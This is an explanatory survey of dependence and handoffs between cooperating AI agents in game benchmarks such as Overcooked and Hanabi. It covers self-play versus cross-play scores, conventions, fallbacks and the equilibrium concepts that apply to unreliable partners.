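# Reliance and handoffs between cooperating AI agents: what happens when a partner changes or fails

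## How cooperating agents come to depend on each other

Cooperating AI agents are programs that act in the same environment and work towards the same goal. Agents that learn a task together often divide it, and one agent's work may then be useless unless another does its part. This division can be very efficient, but the team may perform much worse when a member leaves, slows down or breaks. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in cooperative games, especially a simulated kitchen called Overcooked, and more recently in teams of language models that share office and coding work.

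Counter Circuit, one of the Overcooked kitchens, is a ring-shaped corridor around a long counter, with onions on one side of the ring and cooking pots on the opposite side. A cook can carry an onion around the ring to a pot, or set it on the counter for a partner on the far side to pick up and cook, and go back for another. Passing it across the counter takes two extra actions, putting the onion down and picking it up again, but saves the walk. This is faster only if the partner collects the onions, because otherwise they sit on the counter uncooked.

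Leaving the onion for the partner is a handoff, in which one agent leaves an object, a result or a subtask that another must take up for the work to be useful. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) calls the two agents the giver and the receiver. The giver's action creates a condition that the receiver's action requires, such as an onion being on the counter. The giver can waste its trips if the receiver never collects the onions, and a receiver that has learned to stand by the pots may wait there for onions that never arrive. An agent's dependence, or reliance, is the degree to which its behaviour succeeds only if its partner does a particular thing. Its fallback is what it does when the partner doesn't, such as carrying the onion round to the pots itself.

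### How agents learn to rely on a partner

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In most of the game experiments, agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In a fully cooperative game the agents have a shared reward, so both cooks receive the same points for a soup, whoever did the work.

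The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which an agent learns together with copies of itself or with one fixed set of partners. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) define the aim of self-play as finding the two policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise J(π₁, π₂), the total reward the pair can expect, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. This objective doesn't measure how well either policy works with any other partner. Suppose that early in training one cook happens to drop an onion on the counter, and the other finds it and cooks it. The points for the soup strengthen both habits. The first cook now leaves onions there slightly more often, so the second gains more by looking there, and so on until each policy fits the other closely.

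The exact spot on the counter hardly matters, as long as both cooks use the same one. Such a choice is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners use it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles at random on swerving left or right. Two robots from the same run pass safely, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

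Researchers therefore score agents twice. The self-play score is what agents earn with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score is what agents earn when each comes from a separate training run. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, define the gap as the plain difference:

gap = self-play score − cross-play score

Researchers repeat the same training several times from different random starting points, then have agents from each run play with agents from every other run. The scores fill a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) divides the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal averages by the diagonal average, which gives the loss as a share of what the agents earned with their own partners. This share is more convenient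 than the raw difference for comparing games with different point scales.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a small game. Two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn one point if they choose the same one. A pair trained together in self-play settles on one lever and scores 1 every time. Players from separate training runs have settled on levers at random, so they match one time in ten and average 0.1 points, 90 per cent less than in self-play. Hu and colleagues introduced the term "zero-shot coordination" for the task of avoiding this loss by working well with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first.

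It is less clear how much a drop in score after a change of partner reveals about the agents. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) treat the drop as a sign that a convention existed, though not of what it was or where the agents used it. Gessler and colleagues are more cautious. They say the drop may also come from training that went badly, or from what they call poor state coverage, where differences in route and timing that are harmless in themselves put the partner in situations it never met in training. The cautious reading seems better for a kitchen, where a plate on an unexpected counter may confuse an agent that agrees with its partner about how to make soup.

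A small gap does not show that agents are independent, either. If a task allows only one sensible way to divide the work, agents from separate runs may all learn that division and score well together, even though each would score nothing with a partner that stood still. An agent that plays badly with everyone also has a gap near zero.

### The rules and layouts of Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a research version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. A standard game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stays put, or interacts with the square in front, for example by taking an onion from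 a dispenser or setting it on a counter. Dispensers never run out of onions or dishes.

Under these rules, one soup needs at least nine interactions: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, fill it and serve the soup. The soup earns 20 points however the two cooks split these interactions, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone who did what.

Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and almost all later work uses some of them. They are all tiny. Forced Coordination is five squares by four and Counter Circuit is eight by five, according to the documentation of Multi-User Gymnasium, a tool for running such games in a browser. The layouts differ a great deal in what a partner has to do.

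In Cramped Room, both cooks share one small space with a single pot. Either could do every step, and each mainly needs the other to keep out of the way. Coordination Ring is also mostly about movement. The onions, dishes and serving counter are in one corner and the two pots are in the opposite one, with a single loop of free squares between them. The cooks can go round clockwise or anticlockwise equally well, as long as both go the same way. This convention involves no handoff, but an agent can come to rely on its partner's direction of travel just as it can rely on a partner to pass it onions.

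In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the cooks work in separate areas, each with everything needed to make soup alone, and both can reach the two pots in the middle. According to *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, one cook is close to the serving counter and far from the ingredients, and the other is the reverse. The team does best if the cook near the ingredients fills the pots and the cook near the serving counter empties them. The handoff happens at the pot, and a cook that waits for its partner to empty one is relying on that partner, although it could do the job itself.

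In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two cooks. One has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving counter. Neither can serve a soup alone, so they have to cooperate, whereas in Counter Circuit cooperation is optional. The layout is also hard to learn. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that the cook at the pots can practise only after the other has passed something across, which seldom happens while both act at random. Carroll and colleagues eased early training in all their layouts with small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and filling a dish with soup, and they gradually reduced these rewards to zero. They gave no such reward for placing an onion on a counter where the partner could reach it, so the agents had to learn the value of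 that step from what came after it.

In Counter Circuit, a cook can do the whole job by walking around the ring, and Carroll and colleagues describe passing onions over the counter as a non-obvious strategy. Because the layout does not require the cooks to rely on each other, it is the one where dependence is most clearly learned. However, an agent that hands nothing over may still need its partner to move. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a version of this kitchen with added tomatoes, where the corridor is one square wide and the cooks cannot pass each other.

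The standard layouts have only onions and one recipe, so a cook always knows which dish its partner is making, though it may not know where the partner will go. Later versions add tomatoes, more recipes or a restricted view of the kitchen. These versions differ widely in difficulty, and a score on one is a poor predictor of a score on another.

### Other test beds

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5. The team scores up to 25 points but loses them all if it misplays three cards. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) because players see everyone's cards except their own and can share information about cards only through hints on colour or rank. The team starts with eight hints. Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so good players read more into a hint than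 its literal content. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for which "red" or "yellow" meant that the newest card was safe to play, a code that no human partner would guess.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect scattered food items. Every agent and every item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, released a version in which experimenters can vary how much agents need partners, including by setting the levels so that all agents must take part.

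In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), each soldier or vehicle on one side of a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II is controlled by its own agent, which has a limited field of view. The agents fight the game's built-in program and are usually scored by the share of battles they win. The paper notes that an agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one, which is a serious handicap when the agent should change its plan after losing a teammate.

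*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of more than 50 small worlds, some cooperative and some not, with more than 250 test situations. Researchers can train agents freely in each world, then place them among unfamiliar agents held back for the test. The collection includes the five Overcooked layouts, with tomatoes in place of onions.

### Three things that can happen to a partner

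A competent stranger may replace an agent's partner. The newcomer may be a person or an agent from another training run, and it has its own habits. In the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit, it might carry its own onions around the ring while the first cook's onions sit unused on the counter. Neither cook is at fault, since both can make soup. The choice of stranger affects what a low score shows. *ZSC-Eval* lists the partners that Overcooked studies have used: people, programs that imitate people, agents from self-play, agents trained to adapt, hand-written specialists, and agents that act at random. An agent that acts at random is hardly competent, so a low score with it is better evidence of how an agent copes with a useless partner than of a clash of conventions.

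A familiar partner may also change its timing or skill while keeping the same division of labour. For example, it may still collect the onions, but do so late or drop some in the wrong place. Melting Pot has a similar test in which the partner is a "semi-skilled apprentice", a version of the skilled cook from earlier in its training. The agent must then decide how long to wait before doing the job itself. Replacing a partner usually changes habits, speed and skill together, so an experimenter must vary one and hold the others fixed to find out which the agent was relying on.

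Finally, the partner may stop working or do harm. Several of the Melting Pot kitchens include a partner that never moves, and the agent under test has to notice this and make the soup alone, sometimes without a dispenser that the partner is blocking. A harmful partner is harder to handle than an absent one because it can undo or block work that the agent would otherwise have finished alone, for instance by carrying off the onions or deliberately blocking the corridor. Agapiou and colleagues include no motionless partner in their tests for Forced Coordination, where an agent with such a partner could not serve any soup, however well it had learned to cook.

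## Theory: when relying on a partner pays, and why training hides the risk

The cooks have to cooperate in Forced Coordination, but cooperation is optional in Counter Circuit. Researchers define this distinction precisely in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal.

### Required and optional cooperation

In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) say that a task requires cooperation if the team can reach the goal but no single member can. Every successful plan for such a task includes actions by at least two agents. Cooperation is optional if at least one member could do the task alone.

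Most standard planning problems that require cooperation involve agents with different abilities. For example, if each truck must stay in its own city, a parcel that has to travel within two cities and between them needs two trucks and a plane. A hypothetical "super agent" with all the team's abilities could usually do such a job alone. Forced Coordination is one of these problems, since a cook that could reach both sides of the counter would need no help.

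Identical agents can also need each other. If two parcels at the same depot must go to different towns and all the roads are one-way, a truck that delivers one parcel can't return for the other. Zhang and Kambhampati also describe a diamond theft in which lifting the diamond locks the room's door, and the switch that unlocks it is outside. A lone thief is trapped, but a partner who left the room beforehand can press the switch. They call this a causal loop, because taking the diamond locks the door and the locked door stops the thief from moving the diamond out. They prove that if the agents have the same abilities, can move freely between situations and face no causal loops, any one of them can do the task alone.

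Zhang and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a task requires cooperation is, in general, PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no known method solves all such problems in a practical amount of time. The proof takes any planning puzzle for one agent and adds a helper whose single action achieves the goal, but only after the original agent has taken one easy step. The pair can always succeed, so the task requires cooperation exactly when the original agent could not have solved the puzzle alone. A fast test for required cooperation would therefore also be a fast test of whether any planning puzzle has a solution, a problem that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete in 1991. In a kitchen of forty squares, though, a designer can usually see whether cooperation is required by looking at the map.

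The definition covers only whether the team can reach a goal, not how long it takes. One cook can make soup in Counter Circuit, but perhaps not as many soups in 400 steps as two cooks can, so a high enough target may require cooperation in the same kitchen. Zhang and Kambhampati treat actions as instantaneous and say that adding time can only make required cooperation more common. The definition also applies to the team as a whole, so cooperation counts as optional if one agent could do everything and its partner nothing, even though the weaker agent depends completely on the stronger one.

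When a task requires cooperation, no policy can remove an agent's dependence on its partner. Training may help the agent cope with a slow or clumsy partner, but if the partner stops for good, the agent cannot finish the task. When cooperation is optional, the agent can choose how much to rely on its partner.

### Why a partner's mistake hurts more in a cooperative game

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the risk with two small games in which an AI agent moves and a person then replies. In the cooperative game, both receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because it expects the person to choose the best reply, which would earn them 8 each. The person makes a mistake, and they each get 1, the worst result in the game. The other game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent expects the person to choose the reply that is worst for the agent, so it picks the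 move that would still earn it 3. When the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7.

The difference comes from what each agent calculates. Write u(a, b) for the agent's payoff when it chooses a and the other side chooses b:

zero-sum game: choose a to maximise the minimum of u(a, b) over b

cooperative game: choose a to maximise the maximum of u(a, b) over b

In the zero-sum game, an agent that has found the strategy with the best worst case is guaranteed at least the expected result, so an opponent's unexpected behavior either makes no difference or helps the agent. A poorly trained competitor has no such guarantee and can still lose to an unusual opponent. In the cooperative game, the expected result is already the most the pair can get, so unexpected behavior from a partner either makes no difference or lowers the pair's result.

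Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a zero-sum game in which one player earns 6.71 points against a particular opponent but could guarantee only 4.74 against a perfect one. The extra two points come from the opponent's poor play. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a self-play score is a property of the pair and doesn't measure either policy separately. In a cooperative game, the score overstates both agents' ability because each has a partner that does exactly what it needs.

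### A worked example of passing and carrying

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. A cook has an onion and three options. It can pass the onion over the counter, which earns 12 points if the partner takes it and 2 if not. It can carry the onion to the pot itself, which always earns 8. Or it can pass the onion and keep an eye on it, then go back and carry it if the partner has not taken it within a set time. This timed fallback earns 11.5 if the partner takes the onion, since watching costs a little time, and 7 if not. If the partner takes passed onions with probability p, the average payoffs are:

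pass: 12p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 10p

pass with fallback: 11.5p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 4.5p

carry: 8

| Chance that the partner takes the onion | Pass | Pass with fallback | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12.00 | 11.50 | 8.00 |
| 0.9 | 11.00 | 11.05 | 8.00 |
| 0.6 | 8.00 | 9.70 | 8.00 |
| 0.3 | 5.00 | 8.35 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 7.45 | 8.00 |

The fallback is the best of the three options when p is between about 0.22 and 0.91. Carrying is best below that range, and plain passing is best above it, when the partner is very reliable. Without the fallback, passing beats carrying when p is above 0.6.

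Self-play supplies such a partner. The receiver learns to collect onions because they keep arriving, so p rises towards 1. At p = 0.99, plain passing earns about 0.4 points more per onion than the fallback, so training favours it. If a stranger with p = 0.3 then replaces the partner, the cook that passes without a fallback earns 3.35 points less per onion than it would have with one. Researchers measure performance with the training partner but usually not with a stranger, so they usually miss this loss.

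Self-play would probably weaken the fallback even if watching the onion had no downside. At p = 0.99, the partner leaves only one onion in a hundred on the counter, so the cook gets very little practice at noticing an abandoned onion and going back for it.

### How chains of handoffs compound

Many tasks involve several handoffs in a row. If each of n handoffs succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. At 95 per cent per handoff, a chain of ten succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For nine in ten such chains to succeed, each handoff would have to work about 99 per cent of the time. Fallbacks could raise the rate from 95 to 99 per cent by rescuing four out of five failed handoffs.

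This formula underestimates success when failures have a common cause. A partner that breaks down before one run in twenty and otherwise never misses will complete all ten handoffs in 95 per cent of runs. The formula also applies poorly when one failure does limited damage. In Overcooked, a missed onion delays a soup but does not ruin earlier soups, so scores should fall less steeply than pⁿ.

### Why learners may avoid handoffs in the first place

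Compounding also affects agents while they are learning. They must sometimes try random actions to discover what works, and this disturbs the others. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring at a given moment is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*). With ten agents that each explore 5 per cent of the time, at least one is exploring 40 per cent of the time. A plan that needs every agent to do its part will therefore often fail during training, even if it would work perfectly afterwards.

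Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which this leads learners to the wrong answer. Two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent chooses C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best plan is for both agents to choose A. But while the partner is still choosing at random, A earns −3.33 on average, B earns −4.67 and C earns 1.33. Agents that learn from these averages both settle on C and receive 4 instead of 10. Both choosing C is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. An agent that switches to A or B while its partner stays with C earns 0.

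Matignon and colleagues call the better outcome a shadowed equilibrium. One equilibrium shadows another if an agent that deviates alone from the shadowed one can receive less than the worst payoff any agent could get by deviating alone from the first. Here, deviating from the 10-point equilibrium can result in −20, while the worst result of deviating from the 4-point equilibrium is 0. The lever game has no shadowed equilibrium because all ten levers are equally good and equally risky.

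Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, trace the problem to each agent storing one value for each of its own actions, even though the reward depends on both agents' actions. Each agent therefore averages the 10 points for a successful A with the −20 for a failed one. An agent that could see its partner's choices could record the two cases separately and would learn that A is worth choosing with the right partner.

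In the onion example, a partner early in training might take passed onions only a tenth of the time. Passing then earns 3 and carrying earns 8, so the cook learns to carry. Its partner then finds no onions on the counter and can't learn to collect them. Biswas and colleagues use shadowed equilibria to explain why agents often fail to cooperate in kitchens where cooperation is optional, and add that agents seldom try cooperative strategies during training. The explanation is plausible but fits these kitchens only loosely. A wasted onion loses the cook a little time, which is far milder than a penalty of −20, and agents that seldom try a handoff might fail to learn it even if failures carried no penalty.

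Some learning methods counter this problem by making agents optimistic. In a method that Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, each agent remembers the highest return it has ever had from an action and ignores the failures, assuming that a partner's exploration caused them. According to Matignon and colleagues, this provably finds the best joint policy if the game itself contains no randomness. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that if the game does contain randomness, an agent can mistake a lucky reward for successful cooperation.

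Optimism has another drawback for an agent that will later meet other partners. In the onion example, an optimistic cook would record 12 for passing, 11.5 for the fallback and 8 for carrying, no matter how rarely its partner took the onion, so it would always choose plain passing. Matignon and colleagues propose a milder method, hysteretic learning, in which an agent raises its estimates quickly and lowers them slowly. If it lowered them a tenth as fast as it raised them, it would come to value a partner that takes 30 per cent of onions as though it took about 81 per cent. Methods that help agents discover handoffs can therefore also make them overrate their partners.

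### The stag hunt

Game theorists study the same conflict in the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch hares alone. With the numbers from the kitchen, hunting the stag earns a hunter 12 if the other joins in and 2 if not, while hunting hares earns 8 either way. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either should hunt hares, which earn 8 against an average of 7 for the stag. This makes hunting hares the risk-dominant equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents learning independently from noisy experience tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when everyone would earn more at another.

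A fallback can make passing the onion safer than carrying it. With a partner that is equally likely to take the onion or leave it, passing with the fallback earns 9.25, while carrying earns 8. This suggests that a fallback could help agents learn to cooperate, as well as protect them later, if they learn it early enough.

The comparison with the stag hunt is imperfect because each hunter keeps its own catch, and one who leaves to hunt hares loses nothing by abandoning the other. Two cooks share their points, so a cook that ignores a passed onion also hurts itself. Their only problem is that neither knows what the other will do.

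### Equilibria that allow for mistakes and faults

Nash equilibrium gives little protection against an unreliable partner because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one cook passes an onion and the other collects it, neither gains by changing. But if the second cook stops collecting anyway, the pair's payoff for the onion falls from 12 to 2.

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) proposed a stricter equilibrium concept, now usually called trembling-hand perfection, to deal with situations that never arise if everyone follows the plan, such as an onion left uncollected. A Nash equilibrium can include a foolish response to such a situation because the players never have to use it. In a perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy must still be a best reply when the others make every possible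 mistake with some very small probability that shrinks towards zero. Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember what they have seen and done has at least one such equilibrium.

This requirement rules out some bad habits. Suppose one cook always carries its onions and the other never checks the counter, although checking has no downside. Never checking can't do better than checking, and it does worse if an onion is there. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that perfect equilibria exclude such choices when players choose complete strategies in advance. Perfection also requires a cook that notices an abandoned onion to respond sensibly, for instance by carrying it to the pot.

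However, trembling-hand perfection does not justify a precaution that lowers the score when the partner does its part. The timed fallback loses half a point in that case, so it is worth using only if the partner fails more than about 9 per cent of the time. As the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero, plain passing becomes the better choice. Trembling-hand perfection therefore has the same limitation as self-play, since both assess a policy with a partner that almost never fails.

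Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, allow for players that behave in any way at all, whether because they are faulty or because they want something unexpected. They call a joint strategy t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off:

uᵢ(σ₋T, τT) ≥ uᵢ(σ)

Here σ is the agreed joint strategy, T is the group that departs from it, τT is whatever the group does instead, and uᵢ is the payoff of any player i outside the group. A strategy is k-resilient if no member of a group of up to k players can gain when the group departs from it. A (k, t)-robust strategy combines the two protections.

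Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, shows that an agreement can be resilient without being immune. In a bargaining example, each person gets 2 if everybody stays at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group can gain by leaving, so the agreement to stay is resilient to groups of any size. But it is not even 1-immune, because one person who leaves cuts everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

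When all agents in a cooperative AI team share one payoff, the best joint plan is automatically resilient, since no group can gain by leaving a plan that already earns the maximum. Immunity is harder to achieve. Under required cooperation, where the team scores only if both agents act, no plan that earns anything is 1-immune, because either agent could reduce the payoff to zero by doing nothing.

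Abraham and colleagues define immunity as all or nothing, so plain passing and passing with a fallback both fail the test. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) uses a softer version in which a player may lose at most r points when other players deviate. In the onion example, r is 10 for plain passing, 4.5 for passing with the fallback and 0 for carrying. r is a convenient measure of dependence, but the least dependent option is not always the best. Carrying earns less than passing with the fallback whenever the partner takes at least a quarter of the onions.

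What the faulty player can do also matters. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) adds a version of immunity for players that crash, which covers a partner that stops working but not one that does harm.

Halpern points out that robust equilibria don't exist in general once a strategy must withstand more than one player acting for its own gain. Spare capacity sometimes makes them possible. Abraham and colleagues study secret sharing, in which each of n players holds a piece of a secret and any m pieces are enough to reconstruct it, so the group can manage without some of its members. If each of ten agents independently does its part 95 per cent of the time, a plan that needs all ten succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, while one that needs any eight succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. A team of two cooks has no spare members, so it is protected only if one cook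 can do the other's job.

### What the models leave out

The onion example treats p as fixed and known, but a cook can learn about its partner by watching the counter. Suppose that nine partners in ten take 99 per cent of passed onions and the tenth takes only 30 per cent. The average is about 92 per cent, so plain passing is narrowly the best of the three options for a cook that can choose only once. A single uncollected onion raises the chance that the partner is the unreliable one from 10 per cent to about 89 per cent. A cook that passed until the first failure and then used the fallback would lose very little with either kind of partner. It would need experience with unreliable partners to act this way, and self-play does not provide that experience.

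The partner's behaviour may also depend on the giver's fallback. Taking an onion earns the team 10 points more than leaving it when the giver has no fallback, but only 4.5 points more when the giver will come back for it. During training, a partner whose mistakes the giver always repairs has less incentive to become reliable, and the two may end up doing the same work twice.

The example also assumes that the cook can tell when a handoff has failed. In practice, an uncollected onion may mean that the partner is slow, busy with a plate, or broken, and the right waiting time differs in each case. If the cook goes back too early, it may collide with a partner that was about to take the onion. Unlike games with switching faults, the example also doesn't allow for a partner that breaks down partway through.

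Finally, the equilibrium concepts assume that players can work out a best reply in any situation. A neural network learns only from the situations it meets in training, and its behaviour in others may be far from a best reply. If no one picks up the onion a cook has put on the counter, the cook might sensibly carry it to the pot itself, or it might stand still for the rest of the game. The theory cannot predict which an agent will do, so researchers have to pair it with a different partner to find out.

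## Experiments that replace the partner with a stranger

### People as partners

By 2019, agents trained by self-play and similar methods could compete with experts at games such as Go and StarCraft, even though they had never played against a person in training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these methods would do much worse in cooperative games, where a partner's mistakes hurt the agent too, and tested this in their five Overcooked layouts.

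The researchers first built programs that imitate people. For each layout, they recorded about 16 games between two people, split the games into two sets and trained a separate model on each. They used behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to predict what a person would do next in a given situation. They then used one model to train agents and kept the other back as a test partner.

The test partner then played 400-step games with agents trained in self-play, agents from a group of three that had trained together, and agents trained with the first human model. Any of these agents might score lower than in self-play just because the test partner was a weaker cook. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the test partner and used its result to estimate the score a well-adapted agent could reach.

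The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the test partner they fell far short of this estimate and struggled to earn even as much as the first human model did in their place. Training in a group of three did not fix this. Agents that had trained with the first human model came closer to the estimate.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with only one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with a human model scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) only after the researchers excluded 41 games, in many of which people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

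The effect may be smaller because people adapted to the agent, which the imitation models could not do. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was blocking it, and people learned to step aside. A flexible partner can therefore hide an agent's dependence by doing what the agent needs.

Carroll and colleagues also watched the games to see what went wrong, though they call their explanations speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. They waited for the person to take a soup from it while the person was busy filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually expected players to move in one direction for each part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

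The results are hardest to interpret in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two layouts where cooks pass onions across a counter. The imitation models performed much worse than an average person in these layouts, but about as well as one in the other three. An agent that did badly in these two layouts had a partner that was both unfamiliar and poor at the job, so either could explain its low score.

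### Secret codes in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues found an even larger drop in the card game Hanabi, using only AI agents. They proposed a remedy, Other-Play, and illustrated it with a variation on the lever game in which nine levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and a tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine better levers. Two strangers who do this match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. They would score much higher by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can identify without having agreed on it.

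Other-Play trains agents to look for such choices. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of swapping labels that leave the game itself unchanged, such as exchanging two levers that pay the same. In each training game, the program shuffles these labels separately for each agent. If φ is one such relabelling, drawn at random, the training objective becomes:

maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

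A partner that always chooses "lever 3" can now end up at any of the nine equal levers, so the agents can't learn to choose the same one. The 0.9 lever stays where it is because no other lever gives the same reward. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents settled on it and scored 0.9 with their own partners and with strangers.

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable in the same way. With the colours shuffled, a hint that one agent gives as red may reach its partner as blue, so the pair cannot develop a code in which red means "play your newest card". Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs, and played 10,000 games with every pair. Two of the methods included an extra task, in which the agent had to predict whether its cards were playable, discardable or unknown. The average scores out of 25 were:

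| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Plain self-play agents lost about 90 per cent of their score when paired with strangers. The researchers inspected the agents' play and found one that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

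Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, even though it doesn't shuffle the colours, so colour codes can't be the only problem. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on what a hint literally reveals. Other-Play also leaves some codes intact. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

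A more basic problem with Other-Play is that two plans can be equally good under it, so different training runs may learn different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* demonstrates this with a game of two identical levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's choice after the first round. They can only guess in the first round, but if they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan averages 0.5 points per game. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first, and they average −0.5. The paper suggests that the gap of more than 8 points that remains in Hanabi after plain Other-Play may come from such ties.

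### The same test in five kitchens

Gessler and colleagues ran the cross-play test in all five Overcooked layouts. They trained ten agents separately in each layout and had every pair play 500 games.

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 1% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 0% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 55% |
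| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 31% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 64% |

Scores varied widely around these averages, so the effect of changing a partner in these kitchens is hard to predict. In Forced Coordination, some pairs of strangers did as well as agents that had trained together, while others averaged less than one soup per game. In Counter Circuit, some pairs scored high, many scored low and some failed completely.

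Handoffs alone don't explain the losses. Agents lose a lot in both layouts where they pass onions over a counter, but they lose the most points in Coordination Ring, where no handoff is needed. They lose nothing in Asymmetric Advantages, where the best plan includes a handoff at the pots. Forced Coordination, the only layout where soup is impossible without a handoff, has the smallest loss of the three difficult layouts.

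If every training run learns the same handoff, it probably causes no trouble in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues suggest that Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages have few high-scoring strategies, so separately trained agents behave alike. Such agents may still depend on their partners, as the self-play agents from 2019 did when they waited at the top pot.

The ranking of the layouts is also unreliable. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten plain self-play agents per layout as a baseline for a new method. When these agents were paired with strangers, scores fell from 200 to 10 in Forced Coordination, from 287 to 41 in Coordination Ring, from 158 to 32 in Counter Circuit and from 253 to 187 in Cramped Room. The score in Forced Coordination therefore fell by 95 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the earlier experiment, although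 agents in both experiments scored about 200 with their own partners.

The two teams trained their agents somewhat differently. Kang and colleagues used a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, and a smaller entropy coefficient (0.01 instead of 0.04). This coefficient sets the size of a bonus that agents receive in training for keeping their choices random. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that it has a "massive influence" on cross-play scores in the cooperative games Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai. The paper proves that with a large enough bonus and a simple form of policy, every training run ends at the same joint policy, so agents score the same with strangers as with their own partners.

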